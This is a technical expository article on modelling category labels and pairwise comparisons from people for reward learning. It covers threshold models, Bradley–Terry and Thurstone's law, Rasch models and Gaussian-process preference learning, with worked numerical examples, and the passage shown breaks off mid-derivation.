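# Ordinal human feedback for reward learning: category labels, thresholds and pairwise comparisons

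## Category labels and comparisons as evidence about a hidden utility

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers estimate, from people's judgements, what a robot, a game-playing program or a language model should aim for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that produces this number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple rule would often reward behaviour that nobody wants. They had people judge video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a function (the reward model) to the judgements, and trained the program to score well on it. In one test, a simulated hopping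 robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgements that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

The method for learning a reward depends on what the researcher asks people to provide. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on robot learning, gives reasons to distrust demonstrations, including that robot arms with many joints are hard to control by hand and that people seem to want a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they do. Asking for a numerical score seems the most direct approach. If people could score a robot's walk and always mean the same thing by a score such as 7.3, fitting a reward model would be ordinary curve fitting.

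People seem to struggle to give consistent numerical scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bluntly states the usual view that a human evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful number but can reliably pick the better of two responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is more measured. It says that numerical scores are more expressive than comparisons, but that people can calibrate them poorly, use them differently from one another, and score differently depending on the order in which they see the examples. Christiano and colleagues also found consistent comparisons much easier for people to give than consistent scores, though they reported no figures for this.

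Treating human ratings as plain numbers is probably not always a mistake. Developers do train on them this way, as *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out, and converting the numbers into pairs doesn't consistently help. In one of its examples, Christiano and colleagues replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. Predicting comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, while neither method consistently won on Atari games. The scores in that test came from the software rather than from people, so the results are evidence about how easily a reward model fits each kind of data, but not about how well people can score.

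People can answer two easier kinds of question. They can place one behaviour in one of several ordered categories, which gives a category label (also called an ordinal label), or they can watch two behaviours and pick the better one, which gives a pairwise comparison. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) collected both from people walking in a motorised leg exoskeleton, with categories such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". For language models, the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a five-step scale from "very poor", for an incorrect or unhelpful text, to "excellent". According to the book, common practice is to train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary data.

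In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain why numbered category labels should not be averaged. The labels 1 to 5 give only an order, so a researcher could rename them 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information, but the averages would change. Treating the numbers as distances can even reverse which of two groups appears to have the higher mean. This mistake is common. In a sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 71 uses of analysis of variance, which treats the numbers as distances, and ten uses of the threshold models they recommend instead.

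### Thresholds on a utility line

A threshold model assumes that each behaviour has a latent utility f, an unobserved number for how good the behaviour is to the person judging it. Many papers call this quantity the reward. The person's answers, which are category labels or choices between behaviours, are evidence about f.

Suppose first that people make no errors. The value of f is a position on a line, with bad behaviours to the left and good ones to the right. With r categories, r − 1 thresholds, b_1 < b_2 < … < b_(r−1), divide the line into r intervals, one for each category. Setting b_0 = −∞ and b_r = +∞ avoids special cases at the ends. A person gives label y exactly when f lies between b_(y−1) and b_y.

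With four categories, "very bad", "bad", "neutral" and "good", and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a behaviour with utility f = 0.4 is labelled "neutral". From the label alone, we can conclude that f is between 0 and 1, but not where. The label "good" means that f is at least 1, with no upper limit. We can order two behaviours from their labels only if the labels differ. The inner categories here are equally wide, but the model doesn't require this. The distance from "bad" to "good" depends on the thresholds, not on the numerals printed beside the words, so the model avoids the mistake of averaging those numerals.

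### Adding noise to the labels

Real people give the same behaviour different labels on different days. The standard way to allow for this is to suppose that the person doesn't judge f itself but a perceived utility,

u = f + c_o · ε,

where ε is a random error centred on zero and c_o is a positive number, the noise scale for category labels. A larger c_o means more erratic labels. The person compares u with the thresholds and makes no further errors.

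The chance of each label then takes three steps. The label is y or lower exactly when u ≤ b_y. Putting in the definition of u and rearranging, this is the event ε ≤ (b_y − f)/c_o. Write g(x) for the probability that ε is at most x. Then

P(label ≤ y) = g((b_y − f)/c_o).

The label is exactly y when it is y or lower but not y − 1 or lower, so one subtraction gives

P(label = y) = g((b_y − f)/c_o) − g((b_(y−1) − f)/c_o).

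Li and colleagues used this formula. The link function g rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and turns a distance on the utility line, measured in units of c_o, into a probability. Because g(−∞) = 0 and g(+∞) = 1, the formula also covers the lowest and highest categories, and the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. Statisticians call this a cumulative link model because the link function gives the cumulative probability, which is the probability of a label at or below a given category.

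Two link functions are common. If ε follows the normal distribution, g is the normal cumulative distribution function and the model is a generalisation of probit. Chu and Ghahramani (2005) used a threshold model of this kind. The other is the logistic function, g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models for language models, describes as the most common. The two curves are similar in the middle, but the logistic one has heavier tails, so it gives large errors a higher probability. Li and colleagues chose it because heavier tails seemed to work better in practice.

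Let A be the behaviour with f = 0.4, and assume the logistic link with c_o = 0.5. The scaled distances from f to the three thresholds are (−1 − 0.4)/0.5 = −2.8, (0 − 0.4)/0.5 = −0.8 and (1 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.2. The logistic function turns these into cumulative probabilities of 0.057, 0.310 and 0.769. The differences between successive cumulative probabilities, starting from 0 and ending at 1, are about 0.057 for "very bad", 0.253 for "bad", 0.458 for "neutral" and 0.231 for "good". The person therefore gives the noise-free answer, "neutral", a little under half the time.

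As c_o shrinks towards zero, the scaled distances grow without limit and the model returns to the noise-free case. At c_o = 0.1, A gets "neutral" with probability 0.980. (A behaviour exactly on a threshold is an exception. However small the noise, it falls on either side half the time.)

At the other extreme, as c_o grows, the probabilities of the lowest and highest categories each approach one half, and the middle categories vanish, so a very noisy person does not use all four categories equally often. This happens because every inner threshold ends up at a scaled distance near zero, where g is one half. At c_o = 5, the four labels for A have probabilities of about 0.430, 0.050, 0.050 and 0.470, because the error is so wide that the perceived utility nearly always lands beyond the outer thresholds. A bored person who keeps pressing "neutral" is also uninformative, but a large c_o with these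 thresholds describes that person poorly.

In reward learning, the label is known and f is not. The same formula, with the label held fixed and f allowed to vary, is called the likelihood. For the label "neutral", the likelihood is highest in the middle of the interval, at 0.462 for f = 0.5, and falls on both sides, to 0.222 at f = −0.5 and 0.016 at f = 3. For "good", it keeps rising with f, so the label gives a soft lower bound on f but no upper bound. If the errors in different answers are independent once the utilities are fixed, the likelihood of a set of answers is the product of their separate likelihoods. A simple way to fit a reward model is to look for the utilities that maximize this product.

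### Two behaviours with the same likeliest label

Another behaviour, B, has f = 0.8, and this person likes it better than A. The thresholds, link and noise scale stay the same.

| Behaviour | Utility f | Very bad | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.057 | 0.253 | 0.458 | 0.231 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.431 | 0.401 |

"Neutral" is the most likely label for both behaviours. If the person labels each behaviour once, with independent errors, the two labels are the same about 33% of the time and so don't rank the behaviours. B gets the higher label about 45% of the time, and A wrongly gets it the remaining 22%.

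More labels would help, but only because of the noise. Without noise, both behaviours would be labelled "neutral" every time, and repetition would add no information. With noise, a hundred labels of each would include about 40 of "good" for B and about 23 for A, and this difference in frequency would reveal their order. In practice this is an inefficient way to learn the order. It also requires the errors to be independent, and a person who remembers having said "neutral" will probably say it again.

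Li and colleagues collected both category labels and pairwise comparisons because a label can give more information per answer, while comparisons can help order the behaviours within a category, which labels reveal little about. A choice between two behaviours yields at most one bit of information, while a label from r categories yields up to log₂(r) bits. With four categories the maximum is two bits, reached only if all four are equally likely beforehand and the person makes no errors.

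### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison involves no thresholds. The person perceives both utilities with some error and picks the behaviour that seems higher, so only the difference between the utilities counts:

P(B preferred to A) = g((f(B) − f(A))/c_p).

Here c_p is the noise scale for comparisons. With the logistic link this is the Bradley–Terry model, which one can also write as

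P(B preferred to A) = e^(f(B)/c_p) / (e^(f(A)/c_p) + e^(f(B)/c_p)).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half. A difference of c_p gives 0.731, and a difference of 2c_p gives 0.881. Some papers multiply the difference by a "rationality coefficient", equal to 1/c_p, instead of dividing it by a noise scale. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* does this in one of its models.

The link again depends on the distribution of the errors. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) gives the two standard cases. Normal errors lead to the probit model, and errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, lead to Bradley–Terry. In that paper, the noise represents real differences in taste between people who share a common utility, rather than error, but the formula is the same. We therefore can't tell from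 a fitted noise scale alone whether one person was careless or many people disagreed.

Labels and comparisons may be unequally noisy, which is a reason to keep c_o and c_p separate. If the only noise came from errors of perception, and these were normal, independent and equally large for every behaviour, c_p would be √2 times c_o, because a comparison involves two such errors and a label only one. In their simulations, Li and colleagues instead assumed that c_o was larger than c_p. They argued that a person must remember everything experienced so far to label consistently, whereas a comparison in their set-up involves only the present behaviour and the one before it. This amounts to saying that the person's thresholds shift over time. Which effect is larger cannot be determined from the formulas alone.

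Bradley–Terry also implies that the error rate approaches zero as the difference in utility grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which caps the chance of a correct choice at 95%.

Even an unlimited number of comparisons cannot show where a behaviour lies on the utility line. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, so only differences in reward are identifiable from comparisons, meaning that only these could be worked out from enough answers (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If the utilities of A and B are both lowered by 3, to −2.6 and −2.2, the person still prefers B exactly as often as before. But if the thresholds stay where they were, the probability of the label "very bad" changes to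 0.961 for A and 0.917 for B.

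## 1927–2005: from psychophysics to Gaussian processes

The idea of treating answers as noisy reports on a hidden quantity comes from psychophysics, the study of how perceived weight, loudness or brightness depends on the physical stimulus. Experimenters knew that a person who compares the same two weights twice may give different answers. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two items are on the hidden scale. If someone prefers specimen B to specimen A almost every time, B is probably far above A, whereas evenly split answers mean the two are close. The method needs no physical scale, so Thurstone could apply it to handwriting and children's drawings as well as to weights.

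### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen produces a perceived value, which varies between occasions around a typical value. The typical value corresponds to the utility f. The standard deviation of the perceived values, which he named the discriminal dispersion, is a noise scale, but each specimen has its own. The dispersion is larger for ambiguous specimens than for clear ones.

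The difference between the perceived values of two specimens, A and B, has mean f(B) − f(A) and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B, where σ_A and σ_B are the dispersions and r is the correlation between the two errors. Let x be the number at which the normal cumulative distribution function equals the proportion of answers that favour B. The law is then

f(B) − f(A) = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

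A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. Thurstone thought that contrast was slight for complex things such as handwriting, and that r = 0 was a safe assumption for them.

The general form of the law has too many unknowns to solve, because each pair has its own correlation and so each new proportion adds an unknown. If all pairs share one correlation, n specimens give n(n − 1)/2 proportions and 2n − 1 unknowns, once one specimen sets the scale's zero point and unit. Solving for them takes at least five specimens, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone's Case V, the simplest of his five versions, sets the correlation r to zero and all dispersions equal. Taking the common dispersion as the unit gives f(B) − f(A) =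 √2 · x. If 69% of answers favour B, x is about 0.5 and the specimens are about 0.7 units apart. Case V is the comparison model with a normal link and a single noise scale.

Assuming equal dispersions can give the wrong distances between specimens. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone took three specimens, A, B and C, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. B lies one of A's dispersions above A, and C lies one of B's dispersions above B. The gap from B to C is therefore 1.5 times the gap from A to B, yet people rank each pair correctly 71% of the time. Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, would make the two gaps equal. It would also predict that people prefer C to A about 87% of the time. The true figure is about 85%, so an experimenter would need roughly a thousand comparisons of that pair to notice the mistake. Reward models that use one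 noise scale for all behaviours can go wrong in the same way.

For a single judge, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of specimens that makes the perceived values normally distributed, so he did not regard normality as an assumption. The definition still has testable consequences, because a spacing that works for one specimen should also work for its neighbours. For a group of judges who each answer once, he accepted that normality is an assumption, but thought it safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

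### Thresholds that move

The later law of categorical judgement extends this reasoning from comparisons to category labels. The perceived value of a behaviour varies, as before, but so does each threshold. Someone may require more of a "good" walk in the morning than in the afternoon. Write σ for the standard deviation of the perceived value and τ_k for that of the threshold b_k. If the errors are normal and independent, the accepted form of the law gives

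P(label ≤ k) = Φ((b_k − f)/√(σ² + τ_k²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

Suppose first that all the thresholds move up and down together, with standard deviation τ. The formula is then an ordinary threshold model with c_o = √(σ² + τ²), so we cannot tell from labels alone whether a person's perceptions or standards are unsteady. Comparisons involve no thresholds, so under the same assumptions c_p = √2 · σ. Labels are therefore noisier than comparisons, meaning c_o > c_p, exactly when τ > σ. The exoskeleton simulations of Li and colleagues assume that labels are noisier, which under this model would require people's standards to vary more than their perception of a single walk.

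If some thresholds vary more than others, the formula can give negative probabilities. Suppose a behaviour has f = 3, the thresholds are at 0 and 1, and the square root in the formula is 2 for the lower threshold and 1 for the upper one. The chance of a label below the lower threshold is then Φ(−1.5), or 0.067, and below the upper threshold it is Φ(−2), or 0.023. Subtracting gives the category between them a probability of −0.044. Rosner and Kochanski (2009) pointed out this flaw in the long-accepted equation in *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)* and derived a replacement. The rating model from signal detection theory, in which the thresholds do not vary, is a special case of their corrected law. Most work on reward learning also uses fixed thresholds, which avoids the problem but ignores any changes in a person's standards.

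### The cumulative link model and proportional odds

Statisticians reached the same formula while developing regression for ordered outcomes. The web text *Ordered regression models* traces the cumulative model to Aitchison and Silvey in 1957 and to McKelvey and Zavoina in 1975. In 1980, McCullagh gave the general treatment that statisticians usually cite. He modeled the hidden quantity as a weighted sum of measured features and estimated the weights together with the thresholds. He showed that iteratively reweighted least squares, which repeats a weighted linear fit until the estimates stop changing, converges to the maximum likelihood estimate. He also discussed nonlinear versions of the model.

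McCullagh singled out two forms of the model as the most useful in practice because they are easy to interpret. The proportional odds model uses the logistic link. The proportional hazards model uses the asymmetric complementary log-log link, g(x) = 1 − exp(−e^x), and, according to *Cumulative Link Models with the R package ordinal*, suits grouped survival times.

To see where the name "proportional odds" comes from, take the logistic link and compute the logarithm of the odds that a label is k or lower:

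log [P(label ≤ k) / P(label > k)] = (b_k − f)/c_o.

For two behaviours A and B, subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A removes b_k and leaves (f(B) − f(A))/c_o. The ratio of A's odds to B's is therefore the same at every threshold. With f(A) = 0.4, f(B) = 0.8 and c_o = 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.23. The odds of "very bad" rather than anything better are 2.23 times as high for A as for B, and so are the odds of "neutral or worse" rather than "good".

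This is a strong assumption. Suppose a new exoskeleton gait usually feels excellent but sometimes makes the wearer stumble, and the wearer calls it "good" 50% of the time and "very bad" 20% of the time. For B, the model gave 40% and 3%. The new gait gets both labels more often than B, which a single noise scale can't produce, because a higher utility always makes "good" more likely and "very bad" less likely. The model can fit the new gait if it has its own noise scale. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a utility of 1 and a noise scale of about 1.44 reproduce both percentages. This change restores the separate dispersion that Thurstone gave each specimen.

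Another remedy is to let a feature have different effects at different thresholds. *On Generalizing Cumulative Ordered Regression Models* describes how researchers in several fields have tried to relax the assumption that these effects are equal, and cites a partial proportional odds model by Peterson and Harrell and a test of proportionality by Brant, both from 1990. But once the effects differ, the curves for two thresholds can cross, which gives the category between them a negative probability.

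### Rasch thresholds

The polytomous Rasch model, which comes from educational and psychological testing, also has numbers called thresholds, but they mean something different. It belongs to the adjacent-category family, one of the three classes of ordinal model that Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, explain alongside the cumulative and sequential ones. As Agresti (1999) put the distinction, these models use the probabilities of single categories rather than cumulative probabilities. For neighbouring categories k and k + 1,

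log [P(label = k + 1) / P(label = k)] = (f − d_k)/c.

In the Rasch model, the two neighbouring labels are equally likely at f = d_k. In the cumulative model, half of all labels fall at or below k when f = b_k. For example, with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 and a noise scale of 0.5, a behaviour at f = 1 gets "good" with probability 0.50 and "neutral" with probability 0.38 under the cumulative model, but the two probabilities are equal under the Rasch model.

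For behaviour A, at f = 0.4, the Rasch formula also gives different probabilities from the cumulative model. Its probabilities for the four labels from "very bad" to "good" are about 0.015, 0.253, 0.562 and 0.169, compared with 0.057, 0.253, 0.458 and 0.231 under the cumulative model. Thresholds fitted under one model therefore give the wrong probabilities when used in the other.

Rasch thresholds need not be in order. If the threshold between "bad" and "neutral" is higher than the one between "neutral" and "good", the probabilities remain valid, but "neutral" is not the most likely label at any utility. The cumulative model's thresholds must be in order because they are the ends of intervals.

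The two models are identical when there are only two categories, so binary data cannot distinguish them. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (Kornbrot, 1978) likewise found that a logistic threshold model and a model based on a different choice rule made different predictions only with three or more categories. Kornbrot had two undergraduates sort eight levels of loudness into eight categories, with and without payoffs that biased their answers, and the data showed no significant departure from the threshold model. An experiment with two listeners judging loudness gives only weak support for applying the model to robot gaits or written answers.

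### What labels alone can determine

Suppose a researcher could collect unlimited labels and so knew every label probability exactly. The utilities, thresholds and noise scale would still not be fully determined. In the cumulative link model they appear only in the combination (b_k − f)/c_o. Adding a constant a to every utility and every threshold leaves this unchanged, since

((b_k + a) − (f + a))/c_o = (b_k − f)/c_o.

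Multiplying the utilities, the thresholds and the noise scale by the same positive number s also leaves the label probabilities unchanged, because s cancels in each scaled distance. For example, multiplying them all by 10 and then adding 50 to the utilities and thresholds gives utilities of 54 for A and 58 for B, thresholds of 40, 50 and 60, and a noise scale of 5. The scaled distances for A are still −2.8, −0.8 and 1.2, so every label has the same probability as before.

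The researcher therefore has to fix two values by convention, for example by setting one threshold to 0 and the noise scale to 1. Some distances don't depend on this convention. On either scale, B is above A by 0.4 times the width of the "neutral" interval, and A is 2.8 noise scales above the lowest threshold. With labels, the researcher can estimate how far a behaviour is from "good", which isn't possible with comparisons, but only in units of the noise scale or of another interval's width. The estimate also depends on the link function, so fitting a normal link to logistic data would give somewhat different distances.

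With four categories and n behaviours, each behaviour contributes three free proportions, because the four must add up to 1. The unknowns are n utilities, three thresholds and one noise scale, minus two fixed by convention, which leaves n + 2. A single behaviour gives three proportions for three unknowns, so the model fits perfectly whatever the person does. Two behaviours give six proportions for four unknowns, and the two spare proportions allow a test of the model. Under the logistic link, the test is whether the odds ratio between the behaviours is the same at all three thresholds.

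All this depends on noise. Without it, one could stretch or squeeze the line inside and between the intervals without contradicting a single answer.

### Ties and graded comparisons

Thurstone's law did not allow the answer "equal". He assumed that any positive difference in perceived value, however small, leads to a preference, and admitted that this is probably not quite right for very small differences. Rao and Kupper dealt with ties in 1967 by putting thresholds on the difference between the items. Let d = f(B) − f(A), and let t be the smallest perceived difference that the person will act on. Then

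P(B preferred) = g((d − t)/c_p) and P(A preferred) = g((−d − t)/c_p),

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. With the logistic link and t = 0, ties vanish and the model is Bradley–Terry again.

For A and B, d is 0.4. With c_p = 0.5 and t = 0.3, the person prefers B with probability 0.550, prefers A with probability 0.198, and calls them equal with probability 0.252. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) treats the same phenomenon under the name "limits of discernibility". A tie is most likely when the two utilities are equal, so observing one moves their estimates closer together. A researcher who discarded ties would lose that evidence.

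More thresholds allow graded comparisons, which Agresti analysed in 1992. Suppose the person can say that B is much worse, slightly worse, about the same, slightly better or much better than A. The perceived difference falls into one of five intervals, so the cumulative link formula applies with d in place of f. Swapping the two items should reverse the answer, so the four thresholds must be symmetric (−t_2, −t_1, t_1 and t_2), which leaves only two unknown numbers. With t_1 = 0.3 and t_2 = 1, the probabilities from "much worse" to "much better" are about 0.057, 0.141, 0.252, 0.318 and 0.231.

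The symmetry also fixes the zero of the difference scale at the point where the items are equally good, so the thresholds can't all be shifted by the same amount. The answers still can't determine the overall scale, because multiplying the utilities, thresholds and noise scale by a common factor leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. Like plain comparisons, graded ones don't show whether A and B are both good or both bad.

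### A prior over utility functions

Thurstone estimated a separate number for each specimen, and linear regression assumes that utility changes linearly with each feature. Neither approach helps much when a robot can walk in thousands of ways and a person will try perhaps thirty of them. In 2005, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani, both at University College London, published two papers that replaced these assumptions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. One paper covered learning from category labels, known as ordinal regression, and the other covered learning from comparisons.

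A Gaussian process treats the utilities of any finite set of behaviours as jointly normal. Its covariance function, or kernel, says how closely the utilities of two behaviours should agree. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used among others

K(x_i, x_j) = exp(−(κ/2) · ‖x_i − x_j‖²),

where x_i lists the features of behaviour i and κ controls how quickly the agreement fades with distance. Identical behaviours have a kernel value of 1 and very different ones a value near 0. The prior mean is zero everywhere. These choices also settle the conventions about the zero and the unit, since before any answers arrive each utility has mean 0 and variance 1. The thresholds and the noise scale can then be free.

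For comparisons, Chu and Ghahramani added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each utility. The probability that B is preferred to A is then Φ((f(B) − f(A))/(√2 · σ)), the formula of Thurstone's Case V. For labels, they used the cumulative formula with a normal link. In both cases, the posterior, or updated belief about the utilities, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihoods of all the answers. The posterior is not normal, and calculating it exactly is infeasible with many behaviours, so both papers use approximations.

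### The Laplace approximation, step by step

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. For comparisons, the peak is the set of utilities that minimizes

S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(z_k) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f,

where z_k is the scaled difference in utility for comparison k, taken in favour of the behaviour that the person chose, and the matrix Σ in the second term holds the kernel values for all pairs of behaviours. The first term penalises utilities that contradict the answers, and the second penalises utilities that the prior considers unlikely. Chu and Ghahramani proved that this is a convex problem, so a search such as Newton's method cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

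A case with one comparison can be worked out by hand. Suppose A and B have a kernel value of 0.5, so the prior variance of their difference d is 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 1. Suppose also that √2 · σ = 1 and that the person prefers B once.

The function to minimize is −ln Φ(d) + d²/2. Setting its slope to zero gives d = φ(d)/Φ(d), where φ is the normal density, and the solution is d = 0.506. At this minimum, the prior contributes 1 to the curvature and the answer contributes 0.512, for a total of 1.512. The approximate posterior for d is therefore normal with mean 0.506 and variance 1/1.512 = 0.661. Splitting the difference evenly around the prior mean puts B at 0.253 and A at −0.253.

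The single answer also lets the model estimate the utility of behaviours the person never saw. If a third behaviour has a kernel value of 0.8 with B and 0.4 with A, its estimated utility is 0.506 · (0.8 − 0.4), or about 0.20. This is positive because the third behaviour resembles B, which the person preferred, more than it resembles A.

To predict the next answer, one divides the mean difference by the combined spread of the noise and the remaining uncertainty: 0.506/√(1 + 0.661) = 0.393. The chance that the person prefers B again is Φ(0.393), or 0.653. Treating 0.506 as the true difference would give 0.694, which is too high because it ignores the uncertainty that remains after a single answer.

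Expectation propagation, which the ordinal regression paper develops alongside the Laplace method, estimates the mean and variance of the posterior instead of its peak. It approximates the likelihood of each answer with a normal curve. It then replaces one of these approximations with the exact likelihood, computes the mean and variance of the result, and adjusts the approximation so that putting it back gives the same mean and variance. It repeats this for every answer until the approximations stop changing. The one-comparison example is simple enough that both methods can be compared with the exact result.

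| Quantity | Laplace | Expectation propagation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of d | 0.506 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Variance of d | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Probability of the answer before seeing it | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Chance of preferring B next time | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.667 |

The posterior is skewed to the right, so its peak lies below its mean and the Laplace method understates the difference. Expectation propagation gives the exact mean and variance here only because there is one answer, and with several answers its mean and variance are also approximate.

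### Learning the noise and the thresholds

The kernel parameter κ, the noise σ and, for labels, the thresholds all affect the result, and somebody has to choose them. Chu and Ghahramani chose the values that maximize the evidence, which is the probability of the observed answers averaged over all the utility functions that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation supplies an explicit formula:

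evidence ≈ exp(−S(f_MAP)) · |I + ΣΛ|^(−1/2).

Here f_MAP is the peak of the posterior, I is the identity matrix, Λ holds the curvature contributed by the answers, and the bars denote a determinant. The first factor is high when some plausible utility function fits the answers well. The second factor lowers the score when the answers narrow the prior a lot. In the one-comparison example, the factors are 0.610 and 0.813, and their product is the 0.496 in the table.

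Extreme values of the noise σ lower the evidence. If σ is very large, each answer has probability close to 1/2, so the evidence for m comparisons is about 2^(−m). If σ is very small, two contradictory answers about the same pair have almost no probability. The evidence is highest when the model predicts about as much inconsistency as the answers show.

The thresholds can be fitted in the same search. To keep them in order, one can write each threshold as the one below it plus a positive gap, and adjust the logarithms of the gaps. The noise and κ must also be positive, so Chu and Ghahramani adjusted the logarithms of both, using the gradient of the log evidence to increase it. The search over these parameters lacks the guarantee that holds for the utilities, so they advised trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence.

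### What the experiments showed

Chu and Ghahramani tested their method for learning from pairwise comparisons against constraint classification with a support vector machine, which turns every comparison into two training examples for a yes-or-no classifier. They took five data sets with numerical targets, such as house prices, and generated each preference by checking which of two targets was larger. After training, each method predicted the preferences for 20,000 further pairs. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times, and the error rates are percentages averaged over those runs.

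| Data set | Training pairs | Support vector machine | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Triazines | 300 | 20.4 | 17.8 |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Boston Housing | 700 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Abalone | 1000 | 18.8 | 17.3 |

The advantage was statistically significant on Triazines, Machine CPU and Abalone. A kernel with a separate κ for each feature lowered the error on Boston Housing to 10.4% but gave no gain on the other four. The preferences in these tests were generated without human judges and never contradicted one another, so the results show that the prior generalises well but provide little evidence about whether the noise model fits people.

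Another test used 201 medical references that experts had labelled for one query, 99 as "definitely relevant", 59 as "possibly relevant" and 43 as "not relevant". Chu and Ghahramani turned these labels into comparisons by drawing pairs from different categories. The two methods did about equally well. This conversion discards information, because 7,465 of the 20,100 possible pairs (37%) share a category and yield no comparison, and the remaining pairs don't show where the thresholds lay.

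The two methods differed more clearly in computing time on these data. The support vector machine's time grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power of 2.2. The Gaussian process's time hardly depended on the number of pairs, because it grows with the cube of the number of distinct items. The Gaussian process therefore suits settings where a person answers many questions about few behaviours, but it becomes slow when there are thousands of behaviours.

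The ordinal regression paper uses the labels directly and fits a single utility function with thresholds. Chu and Ghahramani compared its two approximations with an earlier support vector method on benchmark data and on two practical problems, predicting people's ratings from other people's ratings and analysing gene expression. Their paper on pairwise comparisons describes another way to handle labels, which gives each category its own Gaussian process and requires the observed category to score highest, followed by its neighbours. They considered the single function with thresholds more natural for ordered categories.

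A few years later, *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) added graded comparisons to the same framework. People stated how strongly they preferred one option on a continuous scale instead of just choosing a winner. Learning was faster than with binary choices under ideal conditions, as one would expect when each answer carries more information, and the method seemed about as robust when answers were inconsistent.

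## 2020: one likelihood for category labels and comparisons

Chu and Ghahramani wrote separate papers on labels and comparisons, but both kinds of answer depend on the same utilities, so a researcher who has collected both can fit a single utility function to all the answers. Li and colleagues did this in 2020 for people walking in an exoskeleton. After trying each gait, the wearer gave it a category label and could also say whether it was better or worse than the previous one.

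Image-quality researchers had combined the two kinds of data a little earlier. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, proposed a probabilistic framework for putting both on one scale. A related paper, *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020), treats ratings as numbers, with the average rating a linear function of quality and a normally distributed error in each rating. Li and colleagues instead kept the labels as ordered categories with thresholds.

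### The joint posterior

Let f now stand for the list of all the behaviours' utilities, D_p for the comparisons and D_o for the labels. If the errors in different answers are independent once the utilities are fixed, the probability of all the answers together is a product, and Bayes' rule gives

P(f | D_p, D_o) ∝ P(D_p | f) · P(D_o | f) · P(f).

The last factor is the Gaussian-process prior. The other two are the likelihoods of the comparisons and the labels, each the product of the likelihoods of the individual answers. The noise scales c_p and c_o determine how much each answer counts, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a separate weight for each source.

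Other kinds of feedback can be added to the likelihood in the same way. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a software toolbox for tuning robots, added a factor for suggestions such as "I would prefer a faster gait". They treated a suggestion as a comparison in which the suggested gait was preferred, but gave it a larger noise scale than an ordinary comparison because a wearer may dislike the faster gait after trying it.

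As with comparisons alone, one finds the peak of the posterior by minimizing its negative logarithm, which now has a second sum for the labels:

S(f) = −Σ ln g(z) − Σ ln [g(z_u) − g(z_l)] + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f.

The first sum runs over the comparisons, with z = (f(chosen) − f(rejected))/c_p. The second runs over the labels, where z_u = (b_y − f)/c_o and z_l = (b_(y−1) − f)/c_o are the scaled distances from the utility to the upper and lower thresholds of the chosen category. In the last term, Σ is the matrix of kernel values. Li and colleagues minimized S and used the Laplace approximation around the minimum.

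### How an answer changes the estimate

The slope (gradient) of S shows in which direction each answer moves the estimated utilities. Tucker and colleagues give the derivatives for any link function, and with the logistic link they become very simple. A comparison contributes a slope of

−(1 − g(z))/c_p

for the chosen behaviour and the same amount with a plus sign for the rejected one. Going downhill on S therefore raises the first and lowers the second by equal amounts. The effect is large when the answer was unexpected and almost zero when the current estimates already predicted it. Since the two changes cancel, a comparison says nothing about the average utility of the pair.

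A label contributes a slope for one behaviour only:

(1 − g(z_u) − g(z_l))/c_o.

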